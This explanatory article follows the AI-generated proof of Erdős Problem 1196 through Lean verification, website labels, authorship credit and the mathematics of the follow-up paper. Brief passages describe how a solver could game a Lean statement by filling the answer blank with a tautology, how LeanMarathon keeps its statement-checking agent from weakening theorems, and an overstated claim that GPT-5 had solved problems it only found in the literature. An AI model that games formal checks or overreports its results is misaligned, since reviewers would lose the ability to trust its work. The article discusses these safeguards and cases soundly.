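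Besides the kernel, a reader has to trust the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's collection of mathematical problems in Lean, defines a solution as correct if and only if the kernel accepts its proof and the proof uses no forbidden axiom. The best-known forbidden axiom comes from the command `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. It lets people outline a proof and complete it later, but until it is removed it can "prove" anything.

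Most mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on. A project on a different Erdős problem, about distances between points, publishes such a list on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. The list contains these three axioms and no `sorry`.

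### The proof that Gauss wrote

Scientific American describes Gauss as a language model that works as an agent, carrying out long series of steps by itself. Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc. told the magazine that the company wants to turn whole papers and books into Lean code automatically. Castelvecchi reported that Barreto ran Gauss on the proof of Problem 1196.

The result is a repository called *Primitive Sets Above x in Lean*. The argument takes about a page on paper, but it cites standard estimates such as Mertens' theorem and leaves routine steps to the reader. Lean requires all of these in full, either from its mathematical library, Mathlib, or in the new code. Gauss had already completed a very large project of this kind, on the densest packing of spheres in higher dimensions. Math, Inc. (2026) released about 200,000 lines of it in March, after using Gauss to shorten it from 500,000.

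Alexeev and colleagues write that Math Inc. formalised "a version of our proof" of their first theorem, the bound with the O(1/log x) error. They do not say which version Gauss followed or how much help it had from people. By late April there were several versions, including the raw output, the shortened proof and the proof with an invariant weight.

The exact date of the Lean check is also uncertain. The blog post *21st Century Mathematics* put it within two days of Price's run, but the post's dates are unreliable. Gauss finished at most sixteen days after the run, because heise online had reported the check by 29 April.

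The paper does not list the axioms behind the Lean theorem, but it gives the exact versions of the code and of Lean (4.30.0-rc1, a test release). The Lean version matters because Lean changes often, and code written for one release may fail in the next. Anyone can download these versions, check the proof with Lean's kernel and list the axioms it uses.

A successful Lean check confirms the theorem, but it doesn't show that the proof GPT-5.4 Pro wrote was correct. Whoever translates a proof into Lean has to fill its gaps and may also repair its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues warn that a proof taken from a paper may contain gaps or even errors, and one of the AI agents in their system is assigned to repair them. The evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro's original proof was correct still comes from the people who read it.

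### Reading the formal statement

Google DeepMind's collection contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. The entry for Problem 1196 gives the question in the words of Bloom's site and then in Lean. Piece by piece, the Lean version reads as follows:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `True ↔` | The answer to the following question is yes: |
| `∃ o, o =o[Filter.atTop] 1 ∧` | there is an error function o, with o(x) tending to 0 as x grows, such that |
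| `∀ x > 0, ∀ A ⊆ Set.Ici x,` | for every x > 0 and every set A of numbers that are at least x, |
| `IsPrimitive A →` | if A is primitive, then |
| `∑' (a : A), 1 / (Real.log a * a)` | the sum of 1/(a log a) over the members of A |
| `< 1 + o x` | is less than 1 + o(x). |

This looks like the conjecture, and it requires one error function o(x) to work for every set A. A small change, letting the function depend on A, would make the statement almost trivial. A given set A lies above x only when x is no larger than the smallest member of A, so o(x) could equal the Erdős sum of A up to that point and 0 beyond it, and the inequality would always hold.

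The formal statement would also be false if it were about real numbers instead of whole numbers, a difference of one symbol in Lean. The collection defines "primitive" for many number systems at once. No member of a primitive set may divide another unless the two are *associated*, which means that they differ only by a factor whose reciprocal also belongs to the system. Among positive whole numbers, only 1 has such a reciprocal, so associated numbers are equal and the definition is the usual one. Every real number except 0 has a real reciprocal, so any two positive real numbers are associated and every set of them would count as primitive. A short interval has room for as many real numbers as one likes, so the sum over them could be as large as one likes.

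The `True ↔` at the beginning is left over from how the collection used to write yes-or-no questions, with a blank on the left for the solver's answer. A solver could exploit the blank by filling it with the question itself and proving only that the question is equivalent to itself. With `True` in the blank, the proof has to establish the claim.

#### Division by zero and infinite sums

Lean requires every expression to have a value, so it assigns values where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. For example, it sets 1/0 equal to 0 and gives the value 0 to an infinite sum that does not converge. These conventions make proofs much easier to write, but they can make a false claim provable. The sum of 1/(n log n) over *all* whole numbers n from 2 up is infinite, but Lean gives it the value 0, so one can prove in Lean that it is less than 1.

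Division by zero comes up here only for the number 1, whose logarithm is 0. Since 1 divides everything, the only primitive set that contains it is {1}. Lean gives this set an Erdős sum of 0, although the sum is undefined in ordinary mathematics. This value does not affect the conjecture, which is about what happens as x grows, because {1} lies above x only when x = 1.

Lean assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum, but this doesn't affect the result because no primitive set has an infinite Erdős sum. Erdős proved in 1935 that one finite bound holds for all primitive sets, a theorem Lichtman restates in the abstract of his paper. Without that bound, a primitive set with an infinite sum could be a counterexample to the conjecture and still appear to satisfy the inequality in Lean.

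The formal statement is safe even without that theorem. If A is an infinite primitive set above some x of at least 2, every finite subset of A is also primitive and lies above x. Lean gives finite sums their ordinary values, so the formal statement bounds the sum over each finite subset by 1 + o(x). Because all the terms are positive, the sum over A converges and is also at most 1 + o(x).

Changing the 1 in the last line of the statement to 0.9 gives a quick test for unforeseen loopholes. The new statement should be false, because the products of exactly k primes form a primitive set for each k, and as k grows, the set's smallest member grows without bound and its sum approaches 1. These sums converge, so Lean gives them their true values, and they contradict the new statement. If some convention had made the original statement trivially true, the version with 0.9 would probably have been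 true for the same reason. *Formal Conjectures* recommends tests of this kind, and more than a third of the collection's statements exist to test definitions or develop their basic properties.

#### From the theorem to the formal statement

The entry in the collection asks for less than GPT-5.4 Pro proved, since it allows the error to shrink at any rate. If the theorem in Gauss's code is the first theorem of the paper, as Alexeev and colleagues describe it, then the formal statement follows in a few lines. The theorem gives a constant C > 0 such that

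$$f(A)\le 1+\frac{C}{\log x}$$

for every x ≥ 2 and every primitive set A whose members are all at least x. Now define

$$o(x)=\frac{C+1}{\log x}\quad(x\ge2),\qquad o(1)=o(2).$$

This function tends to 0. The extra 1 in the numerator makes the inequality strict, as the formal statement requires. For x = 1, the set A is either {1}, whose sum is 0 in Lean, or a set of numbers that are all at least 2, to which the bound at x = 2 applies.

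A person can check this deduction easily, but it is separate from the kernel's check of Gauss's code. *Formal Conjectures* has one label for proofs that fill in the exact statement in its collection and another for Lean proofs elsewhere of an equivalent problem. In the second case, someone has to judge whether the two statements are equivalent.

### How a valid proof missed the question

Problem 124 shows what can go wrong when people read a formal statement only after it has a valid proof. In November 2025, Alexeev gave DeepMind's Lean version of the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, and within hours had a proof that Lean accepted. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that "before everyone goes crazy" somebody who knew the Erdős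 problems should confirm that the statement was right. He had the impression that DeepMind's version was faulty.

The Lean statement contained an unintended extra assumption that could have made the problem easier. Aristotle's proof happened not to use it, so the mistake did not affect the result.

The more serious fault was in Erdős's own wording. The problem starts with a few different whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Now list all their powers in increasing order, counting 1 as the zeroth power of each:

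$$1,\;1,\;1,\;3,\;4,\;7,\;9,\;16,\;27,\;49,\dots$$

Can one write every sufficiently large whole number as a sum of entries from this list, using each entry at most once?

When the list includes the ones, the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. If an increasing list starts with 1 and no entry is more than 1 larger than the sum of all earlier entries, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. Let N be any later entry. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of d below N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this up over the chosen numbers d gives at least N − 1, as the criterion requires.

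In the original 1996 paper, Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li had asked for a much stronger result. They wanted every large number to be such a sum even without the ones in the list, or without all powers below any fixed exponent, as long as the chosen numbers have no common factor. Brown's criterion no longer applies because the shortened list starts with 3 or a larger number. Erdős left this condition out in two problem collections from 1997.

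Bloom confirmed in the discussion that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős had asked in at least one place. But it was the easier of two versions, about as hard as a competition problem, and the proof appeared to contribute nothing to the harder one. He speculated that Erdős might have meant to ask the harder version and miswritten it. The Lean kernel had checked the proof correctly, but the question in the 1996 paper was still open.

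Mistakes like these are common. *Formal Conjectures* reports that contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements, and it sorts such faults by origin. By far the most frequent are translation errors, where the original problem is clear but the Lean version is wrong, as with the extra assumption in Problem 124. In other cases, the original problem omits something or differs from what its author intended.

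The original text of Problem 978, for example, left out a necessary condition. The problem asks whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values f(n) that are not divisible by the (k − 2)-th power of any prime. The answer is obviously no if the (k − 2)-th power of some prime divides *every* value of f. A mathematician would exclude such polynomials without saying so, but a Lean statement has to exclude them explicitly. Several attempts to formalise the problem led to a corrected version of the text.

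None of these faults is likely in Problem 1196. The conjecture uses only whole numbers, divisibility and a logarithm. Specialists had been publishing bounds on the same sum for decades, so people had agreed on the question long before anyone wrote it in Lean.

### The rest of the paper in Lean

Alexeev separately formalised Problem 164, Erdős's conjecture about the primes. He used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and wrote the argument in terms of flows instead of Markov chains. His code contains two different proofs of the conjecture.

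When Alexeev and colleagues announced their paper on 4 May, they said that two of its six main theorems had been formalised and that they planned to formalise more before submitting it to a journal. According to the paper, Alexeev's code also includes a third, which states that no primitive set of even numbers has a larger Erdős sum than {2}.

Zhang and colleagues added a Lean proof of a fourth main theorem in June. Their system, LeanMarathon, produced proofs for Problems 1196, 164 and 1217, the last of which concerns long divisibility chains. Counting results from another paper, on Problem 1051, it proved seven target theorems and 258 lemmas and theorems in all, with no `sorry`. At least four of the six main theorems therefore have a Lean proof, and there may be more, because the seven targets cover only four Erdős problems.

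LeanMarathon is designed to prevent a repeat of what happened with Problem 124. Before any serious proving begins, an AI agent compares the Lean version of each target theorem with the statement people supplied, looking for differences in the assumptions, definitions, conclusion and order of "for every" and "there is". This agent never sees the original proof and cannot change the code, so it cannot make a theorem easier to prove. Other agents then work in parallel, each proving one lemma at a time. An automatic check rejects any change that leaves the written explanation and the Lean code with different lists of the lemmas a proof uses.

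Some organisation of this kind seems to help with a paper of this size. Zhang and colleagues also gave both papers to Aristotle, which failed on each after tens of hours.

Problem 1196 has two Lean proofs from different systems. The second adds little assurance about the logic, since the kernel had already checked the first. It is more useful as another attempt to state the theorem in Lean, because an error in the statement could still go unnoticed.

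A Lean proof would be especially valuable for another of the six theorems, which concerns primitive sets of odd numbers. Its written proof requires an inequality between two complicated expressions to hold at every point of an interval. Alexeev and colleagues illustrate the inequality with a graph and leave its verification to interval arithmetic, which computes with guaranteed error bounds. A reader has to trust or repeat that calculation, whereas a Lean proof would have to include it.

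## What does "proved" mean on the Erdős Problems website, and who gets the credit?

The page for Problem 1196 has the label "PROVED (LEAN)". According to a note in a copy of the page from 1 June 2026, this means that the answer is yes and that someone has verified the proof in Lean. Below the question, Bloom writes, "This was solved by GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)", and then states the bound. He refers readers to the comments for refinements and to the eight-author paper for an account of the proof and the method. Price is also thanked near the bottom of the page, which was last edited on 12 May.

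Other people supply the rest of the page. The note that a formal statement of the problem exists comes from a public database, and users can tick boxes to give their opinion. By 1 June, at least a month after Math Inc. had formalised the main result, one user had marked the problem as tractable and reported working on formalising the results. Nobody had marked it as looking difficult.

### What the labels mean

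"Proved" means the answer to the question is yes, and "disproved" means it is no. Another label covers problems resolved in some other way. The site labels three problems "independent" because they have no answer within ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

The addition "(LEAN)" is optional. Jason Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, tracks the database behind the site, which Bloom maintains with Tao. On 17 October 2026 it contained 1,221 problems, and 576 of them counted as resolved:

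| Status | Problems | With a solution in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 336 | 183 (54.5%) |
| Disproved | 139 | 97 (69.8%) |
| Otherwise solved | 101 | 33 (32.7%) |

So nearly half of the "proved" problems have no Lean proof, and for those readers have to rely on the papers Bloom cites. Disproofs more often have Lean versions, perhaps because a counterexample can be a single object that is easy to check.

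A Lean proof also doesn't change a problem's status by itself. In the same snapshot, five problems had a Lean solution but still counted as unresolved. Willems explains that the database may record a Lean solution before a human reviews it and updates the status. Problem 124 shows why that review is needed, since a valid Lean proof there answered the easier of two versions of the question.

The label applies to the question as Bloom words it, which is not always how Erdős worded it. Bloom writes in the site's FAQ that he has sometimes reworded a statement into what he considers the most elegant or readable version, and he asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed its meaning. This makes little difference for Problem 1196, because the question is short and specialists had long agreed on what it means. The database marks the statements of 11 other problems as ambiguous.

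### Who decides, and when Bloom did

Bloom runs the site and decides what to write about each problem, although anyone can send him an update by email or in a comment. He built the list for his own use and, as he told Quanta Magazine, put it online "with the expectation that maybe nobody would use it". AI companies have since adopted it as an informal benchmark. Epoch AI links every solved problem in its own benchmark to Bloom's site for the history and discussion. His labels have therefore become a kind of public record, though he never promised they would be complete. In the FAQ, he answers the question of whether the open and solved labels are up to date with "No, but that is the eventual goal."

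The exact day Bloom changed the label for Problem 1196 is uncertain, but heise online reported on 29 April that the site already marked the problem as solved. He therefore changed it at most sixteen days after Price's run and at least five days before the eight authors announced their paper on 4 May. He cannot have relied on the paper, and the sentence that cites it must have been added later.

It is less clear whether he waited for the Lean check before changing the label. The page may have said just "proved" for a few days while Gauss was still working, or he may have changed the label only once, after the check. The forum discussion was good reason for doing either.

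He was also unusually busy that month. Willems counts 22 problems whose status changed to resolved in April 2026, compared with eight each in February and March. These changes are sometimes reversed. Three problems went back to unresolved in the database in October 2025 and three more that December, but none did between January and mid-October 2026.

### What "open" meant in October 2025

The label "open" is a much weaker claim than "proved", because a problem listed as open may already have a published solution. A public dispute arose over this in October 2025, after OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. Many people thought the model had solved them, but the solutions were in papers that mathematicians had already published.

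In a post on X on 17 October, Bloom called the claim a misrepresentation because GPT-5 had found references he hadn't known about. The "open" status, he explained, "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." In a second post, he called GPT-5 a very useful tool for searching the literature and wrote that there was "no need to describe it as something it's not!" A user of the discussion site Hacker News quoted the posts after the news about Problem 1196.

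Neither side disputed what the model had found, but they disagreed about whether finding a solution in an old paper counts as solving the problem. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to know the answer, since a forgotten paper can be as useful as a new proof. But it matters a great deal when judging what AI systems can do, because searching the literature and inventing an argument are different abilities.

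The site changes a problem from "open" to "proved" whether the proof is new or old, which makes the totals hard to interpret. Willems counts 28 problems newly marked as resolved in October 2025, as many as in January 2026 and more than in any other month he covers. Some of these changes recorded old results. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems went from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the AI boom, and that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

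Tao later started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems on a wiki that others can edit. In the blog post announcing the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, he described the first solution of Problem 1196 as the result of "an autonomous AI query (by the fifth author)", who is Price. By that description, the case is very different from the October 2025 claims, because the model produced a new proof without a person supplying the mathematics.

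### How the label differs from acceptance by a journal

Bloom marked Problem 1196 as proved before any journal could have accepted the eight-author paper. Alexeev and colleagues had not yet submitted it when they announced it. They released an early version because of public interest, but wanted to explore more applications before submitting it.

A journal editor usually asks one or more anonymous referees whether a paper is correct, new, interesting and well written. This can take months or years, and referees seldom check every line of a long argument. Bloom's label covers only the answer to the Erdős problem. Referees would still have to judge whether the paper's other theorems are correct and whether the method is important. But the evidence for the answer to Problem 1196 is stronger than a typical referee's report, because a computer checked every step of a proof and several mathematicians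 rebuilt the argument in public.

Journal publication also matters for prizes. Erdős offered money for many of his problems, from $10 to several thousand, and the Combinatorics Foundation, run by Steve Butler, now pays these prizes. According to Bloom's FAQ, it pays only after a reputable journal has published the solution, and the winner must document that Erdős offered the amount. Bloom lists the highest recorded offer for each problem, but none for Problem 1196. If there had been a prize, neither the raw output nor the Lean proof would have been enough to claim it. The eight authors would probably have had the best claim once a journal had published their paper, even though Bloom names a model as the solver.

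Some mathematicians think that "(LEAN)" could encourage people to value the wrong thing. David Bessis, a former research mathematician who now writes about mathematics, argues in Physics World that people cannot always follow a proof that Lean accepts, and that researchers may then lose the insight they usually get from a proof. He calls the automatic translation of proofs into Lean, at least as some firms do it, "AI slop". François Charton of AxiomMath, a start-up that applies AI to mathematics, replies that software can translate a Lean proof back into a sketch that people can read.

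Bessis's worry hardly applies to Problem 1196, because people understood the argument well before most of them had any reason to look at the Lean code. But the label "PROVED (LEAN)" would be just as accurate for a proof that only a computer had checked, so readers have to look at the comments and the cited paper to find out whether anyone understands the proof.

### Five ways to describe one proof

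People who broadly agree about what happened on 13 April still describe it differently. Bloom writes that GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem and that Price prompted the model. Scientific American wrote that Price "just cracked a 60-year-old problem". Quanta Magazine writes that the eight-author paper resolves the problem, and calls this one of Barreto and Price's more significant results. Tao credits an autonomous AI query by Price. OpenAI (2026), which built the model, gave it less credit than Bloom did, announcing in a post of 28 April that the problem "was solved with help from GPT-5.4 Pro".

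#### The model

The case for crediting GPT-5.4 Pro is that it produced the mathematics, since the prompt copied in pr337h4m's thread gave no mathematical hint. Price was also easier to replace than the model, since Arb Research got more proofs from GPT-5.4 Pro without him. Van Doorn applies this standard to his own work on other Erdős problems. "A lot of my recent papers should be mostly credited to AI," he told Quanta Magazine, because he had not come up with the ideas in them.

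A Lean project on Reservoir about a different problem uses similar wording. It attributes the original proof to GPT-5.4 Pro and calls Barreto and Price its "prompters".

But authorship also means taking responsibility. An author answers questions, corrects mistakes and suffers some embarrassment when a claim turns out to be wrong, as Barreto did over Problem 333. A model can answer questions about a proof, but it has no reputation to lose and nobody can hold it to account. Most journals refuse to list AI systems as authors for this reason. Alexeev and colleagues follow the same practice, describing the model's part in a section headed "Acknowledgments and AI disclosure" and stating that the human authors reviewed the final proofs.

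GPT-5.4 Pro produced a complete argument, and a student who had handed in the same text would have been called its author. One could also treat the model as an instrument and credit only the people who used it, as physicists do with a particle detector, but a detector's data still has to be interpreted. Bloom drew a related comparison when he told Physics World that AI could make mathematics more like particle physics, where machines record the data automatically.

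#### Price

Price chose the problem, used a style of prompt that he and Barreto had developed over several months, and posted the result where experts could see it. He was careful to call the solution "supposed". Any subscriber with access to GPT-5.4 Pro could have done the same, but apparently nobody else had. Without him, the proof would not have existed that week, although someone else might well have found it soon after.

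The case against crediting Price is that he didn't understand what he had. According to heise online, he told Scientific American that he didn't know what the problem was. Quanta Magazine reports that, by his own assessment, he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from these models. If an author has to be able to vouch for a proof, Price could not have published this one alone.

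Price is in a better position as one of eight authors, because his co-authors can vouch for the mathematics. The paper lists authors alphabetically, as is usual in mathematics, so his fifth place does not reflect the size of his contribution. He is the only one of the eight without an institutional address.

A commenter on Hacker News argued that Erdős meant his problems to draw people into number theory, and that whoever solved one could expect a little money and some "minor fame". The commenter objected that people who run AI systems on the whole list take that chance away from newcomers. In this case much of the fame went to a newcomer, Price, who didn't have to learn the number theory to get it.

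#### The people who made sense of the output

The output would have been of little use without people who could judge it. Barreto recognised that it might be special and brought in Lichtman, but Bloom's page names both only as co-authors of the paper, apart from citing Lichtman's earlier results. Credit for the forum's contribution is even harder to divide. Barreto, Sawin and Lowther all worked on the invariant weight, but only Barreto is an author of the paper, and a footnote credits the other two. This may be fair, because Barreto had other reasons to be an author, including his part in bringing the proof to light. But the author list alone doesn't show that Sawin and Lowther contributed.

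Alexeev and colleagues also thank Bloom for creating and moderating the website, where community members first shared many of the paper's key ideas. Journals have no good way to cite a discussion in which dozens of comments built on one another. Bloom's page partly solves this by directing readers to the thread.

Of the five descriptions, Bloom's fits the evidence best because he separates the contributions, crediting the model with the proof, Price with the prompt and the eight authors with the written account. OpenAI's "with help from" suggests that a person did most of the mathematics, which nobody involved has claimed. "Cracked" gives the same impression, although it does convey that nothing would have happened without Price.

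### Two later routes to acceptance

Problem 1196 went from an amateur's forum post to a public discussion that experts joined. OpenAI took a more controlled route on 20 May 2026, when it announced a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the company released the proof with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians assessed its correctness and importance and gave a streamlined version, so experts had examined the argument before the public heard of it. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". The original proof lists only "OpenAI" as its author, so the credit went to a company. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic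 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes. He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reported that computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. Because the proof was already in Lean, a computer could check it without the translation that Gauss had to do for Problem 1196.

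## What did the May 2026 paper add?

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* appeared at the start of May 2026, less than three weeks after Price's run. The bound for Problem 1196 is the first of the paper's six main theorems. Of the other five, two are known results with new proofs, and three settle conjectures that had been open until that spring. Alexeev and colleagues prove all six with random divisibility chains, adapting the chain to each problem.

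### Generating, verifying and digesting a proof

The authors released the paper as a work in progress because of the public interest in Problem 1196. In the announcement by Alexeev and colleagues, Tao used the case to illustrate the difference between *generating* a proof, *verifying* it and *digesting* it. Digesting means turning the proof into a coherent account that relates it to earlier work and to what might come next. Tao wrote that AI tools had made generation and verification extremely fast in this case, but that digestion "remains a slower process that requires expert human attention."

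The dates partly support him. Generating the proof took about 80 minutes, and checking it in Lean took at most sixteen days. A first version of the paper took only slightly longer than the Lean check, but people on the forum had already done much of the digesting, and the authors did not consider the paper finished. No journal appears to have published it by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the authors have submitted it. They may have had other things to do. Quanta Magazine reported in August that Tao had stepped away from the Erdős problems community to focus on getting work done.

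The distinction is also blurred because people used AI to help digest the proof. For example, the zeta process came out of the runs by Arb Research. But experts decided which of these ideas were worth developing. A good test of whether they had understood the proof is whether they could use its idea elsewhere.

### The primes have the largest sum

Lichtman had already solved Problem 164 by proving that no primitive set has a larger Erdős sum than the primes. The new proof of this theorem takes only a couple of pages, given the standard estimates.

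Alexeev and colleagues start upward chains at the primes, with mass 1/(p log p) at each prime p, so the total mass is the Erdős sum of the primes. If the chains carry mass exactly 1/(n log n) through every composite n, then the Erdős sum of a primitive set equals the mass that passes through it. Each unit of mass meets a primitive set at most once, so that sum is at most the total mass. To get such chains, they first design a downward chain that always stops at a prime, and then reverse it.

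The von Mangoldt chain almost does this, but from a power of a prime it can jump straight to 1 without visiting a prime. The remedy is to redirect that jump so that it lands on the prime:

| From | Von Mangoldt chain | Altered chain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 or 1, with probability 1/2 each | always 2 |
| 8 | 4, 2 or 1, with probability 1/3 each | 4 with probability 1/3, 2 with probability 2/3 |
| 81 | 27, 9, 3 or 1, with probability 1/4 each | 27 or 9 with probability 1/4 each, 3 with probability 1/2 |
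| 12 | 6, 4 or 3 | no change |

In general, the altered chain moves from pᵏ to p with probability 2/k, and to each power of p in between with probability 1/k. Once it reaches a prime, it stays there.

The redirected steps bring extra mass to the primes, and the reversal works only if no number receives more than its weight 1/(n log n). As a share of the weight of p, the extra mass is

$$\sum_{k\ge2}\frac{1}{k^2p^{k-1}}=\frac1{4p}+\frac1{9p^2}+\cdots,$$

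which is about 0.164 for p = 2. The slack that Problem 1196 did not need makes room for it. The original chain brings a number m at most x/(x + ½) of its weight, where x = log m/log 2. For m = 2 this is two thirds, so a third is still free. For larger primes the free share shrinks only like 1/log p, while the extra mass shrinks like 1/p, and a short calculation confirms that it always fits.

Now reverse the altered chain by the same recipe as for the von Mangoldt chain, with 1/(n log n) as the weight. The probabilities of the upward steps from any number add up to at most 1, and with any probability left over the chain simply ends. Starting with the right mass on the primes, one can work upwards. The number 6 gets 0.613 of its weight from 2 and the other 0.387 from 3. Every composite n gets its full weight in the same way, because the probabilities of the downward steps from n add up to 1.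 Therefore

$$f(A)\le\sum_p\frac1{p\log p}$$

for every primitive set A. The argument still works if one picks any collection of primes and considers only numbers built from them.

### Even numbers

Number theorists call a prime p *Erdős-strong* if no primitive set of numbers whose smallest prime factor is p has a larger Erdős sum than {p}. If every prime is Erdős-strong, the result for Problem 164 follows by grouping the members of a primitive set by smallest prime factor and adding up the bounds for each group. Lichtman had proved that the odd primes are Erdős-strong but had to work around the case of 2, which remained open.

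For p = 2, the claim is that no primitive set of even numbers scores more than 1/(2 log 2), about 0.721. For example, the set of doubled primes (4, 6, 10, 14 and so on) scores about 0.53.

The proof begins by halving every member of the set. The number 2 becomes 1, so a chain may now end at 1, and the jumps from prime powers to 1 do no harm. The plain von Mangoldt chain therefore works, with the weight 1/(n log 2n). What remains is to show that no number m receives too much:

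$$\sum_q\frac{\Lambda(q)}{q\log(mq)\log(2mq)}\le\frac1{\log(2m)}.$$

As in the proof of Problem 1196, one replaces the logarithms by integrals and uses the bound log 2/(2ʳ − 1) from the eta function. The left-hand side is then at most

$$\int_0^\infty\frac{\log2}{2^r-1}\cdot\frac{1-2^{-r}}{\log2}\,m^{-r}\,dr=\int_0^\infty(2m)^{-r}\,dr=\frac1{\log(2m)}.$$

The factors cancel exactly. The cruder bound 1/r, which was enough for Problem 1196, would have given slightly more than the weight allows.

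### The corrected Banks–Martin conjecture

In 2013, William Banks and Greg Martin proposed a more general conjecture about primitive sets of numbers that are built from a chosen collection of primes and have at least k prime factors each. They conjectured that the set of all such numbers with exactly k prime factors has the largest sum. For k = 1, this means that the chosen primes themselves have the largest sum.

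Lichtman found that the conjecture fails when the collection is all the primes. The sum for the numbers with exactly k prime factors is lowest at k = 6 and later rises towards 1, so it is larger for k = 7 than for k = 6. He suggested restricting the conjecture to odd primes. Alexeev and colleagues proved this version, which had been open.

The von Mangoldt chain can jump over the numbers with exactly k prime factors, so it is no use here without a change. The new chain removes one prime at a time. Forum members had tried such a chain on Problem 1196, but the explicit weight they found for it depended too much on repeated prime factors. Alexeev and colleagues instead keep the weight 1/(n log n) and change the probabilities. From n, the chain divides by p with probability proportional to

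$$v_p(n)\,\frac{p}{p-2}\,\log p,$$

where v_p(n) is again the number of times p divides n. The factor p/(p − 2) is 3 for p = 3 and 5/3 for p = 5, and it tends to 1 for large primes. It makes the chain favour small primes. From 45 = 3 × 3 × 5, the chain divides by 3 with probability 0.71 instead of 0.58.

The extra factor matters most for numbers with many small prime factors. Without it, a large power of 3 would receive about 1.33 times its weight from its odd multiples, and the argument would fail. The extra factor reduces this to about 0.88. When a large power of 3 is multiplied by another prime, the altered chain is more likely to remove a 3 than that prime, so less mass reaches the original power of 3. For p = 2 the factor would be 2/0, so this proof cannot include the even numbers.

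Alexeev and colleagues call the conjecture a unifying "master theorem" for the subject, and its corrected form gives yet another proof of the original conjecture in Problem 1196. Very few large numbers have fewer than k odd prime factors, in the sense that their Erdős sum above x tends to 0, so one can discard them. Sort the rest of the primitive set by how many times 2 divides each member, and divide out the 2s. Each group becomes a primitive set of odd numbers with at least k prime factors. Its sum is at most that of the odd numbers with exactly k prime factors, which is close to 1/2 for large k. Putting j factors of 2 back divides the sum by at least 2ʲ, so the total is at most about

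$$\frac12\Bigl(1+\frac12+\frac14+\cdots\Bigr)=1.$$

A later paper makes the contrast between odd and even sharper. The theorem of Alexeev and colleagues implies that, for odd primes, the sum for exactly k prime factors never increases with k. Padhi (2026), in *Monotonicity of Erdős sums*, proved that it strictly decreases when all the odd primes are allowed, and that it is close to

$$\frac12+\frac{\beta}{2^k},\qquad\beta\approx0.16.$$

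With 2 included, the corresponding sum rises at every step from k = 6 onwards. Padhi traces the difference to a generating function whose behaviour at 2 determines the term of size 1/2ᵏ. When 2 is an allowed prime, the function has a singularity there, which adds a factor of k² and makes the correction negative. Without the prime 2, the nearest singularity is at 3. The proofs use generating functions and interval arithmetic, so this work complements the May theorem more than it applies its method.

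### Long chains inside a set

Problem 1217 is about divisibility chains themselves. Davenport and Erdős proved in 1936 that a set containing a positive share of all whole numbers contains an infinite chain in which each number divides the next. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi asked how many members such a chain can have up to x.

The answer depends on the sum of 1/(a log a) over the members a of the set up to x, divided by log log x. Δ is the upper limit of this ratio as x grows, which is 1 for all whole numbers and 1/2 for the even numbers. Alexeev and colleagues prove that if Δ is positive, the set contains an infinite chain that has at least about Δ log log x members up to x, for infinitely many x. This was an open conjecture, which they prove under a weaker assumption than the original one.

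In many sets, a dense chain is easy to find. The even numbers contain 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which is a far denser chain than the theorem guarantees. But the theorem is close to the best possible for the set of numbers n with at most 1.01 log log n prime factors. Almost every whole number belongs to this set, so Δ = 1. Each step up a chain adds at least one prime factor, so no chain in the set can have more than about 1.01 log log x members up to x.

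The proof starts the upward von Mangoldt chain at 1. The chain passes through n with probability close to 1/(n log n), so for suitable x it meets the set about Δ log log x times on average up to x. At least one chain must meet it at least that often, which gives a long chain for each such x. The hard part is finding a single chain that works for infinitely many x, since the good chains for different x may be unrelated.

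Alexeev and colleagues bound the average of the *square* of the count, to rule out the possibility that the average count comes from ever rarer chains with ever larger counts. A chain that passes through n has at most as many earlier members as n has prime factors, which is about log log n for most n. The average therefore cannot come from a vanishing fraction of chains, and with positive probability a single random chain reaches the required length again and again.

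A forum member had sketched much the same argument in Bloom's thread on Problem 1196, using the zeta process. The sketch adapted a solution from the thread for Problem 1217, which used the variant with one random time for each prime.

### An older inequality

The remaining theorem is a new proof of a result from 2004 by Rudolf Ahlswede, Levon Khachatrian and Sárközy. It measures a primitive set by plain reciprocals. The reciprocals of all whole numbers between y/x and y add up to about log x. For the members of a primitive set in the same range, the total is at most a constant times

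$$\frac{\log x}{\sqrt{\log\log x}}.$$

Here the chain is a simple random walk in which each step multiplies the current number by a random power of a prime up to x. The square root comes from the number of steps. A typical number in the range has about log log x of these prime powers in its factorisation, give or take √(log log x), so no single count has a probability much above 1/√(log log x).

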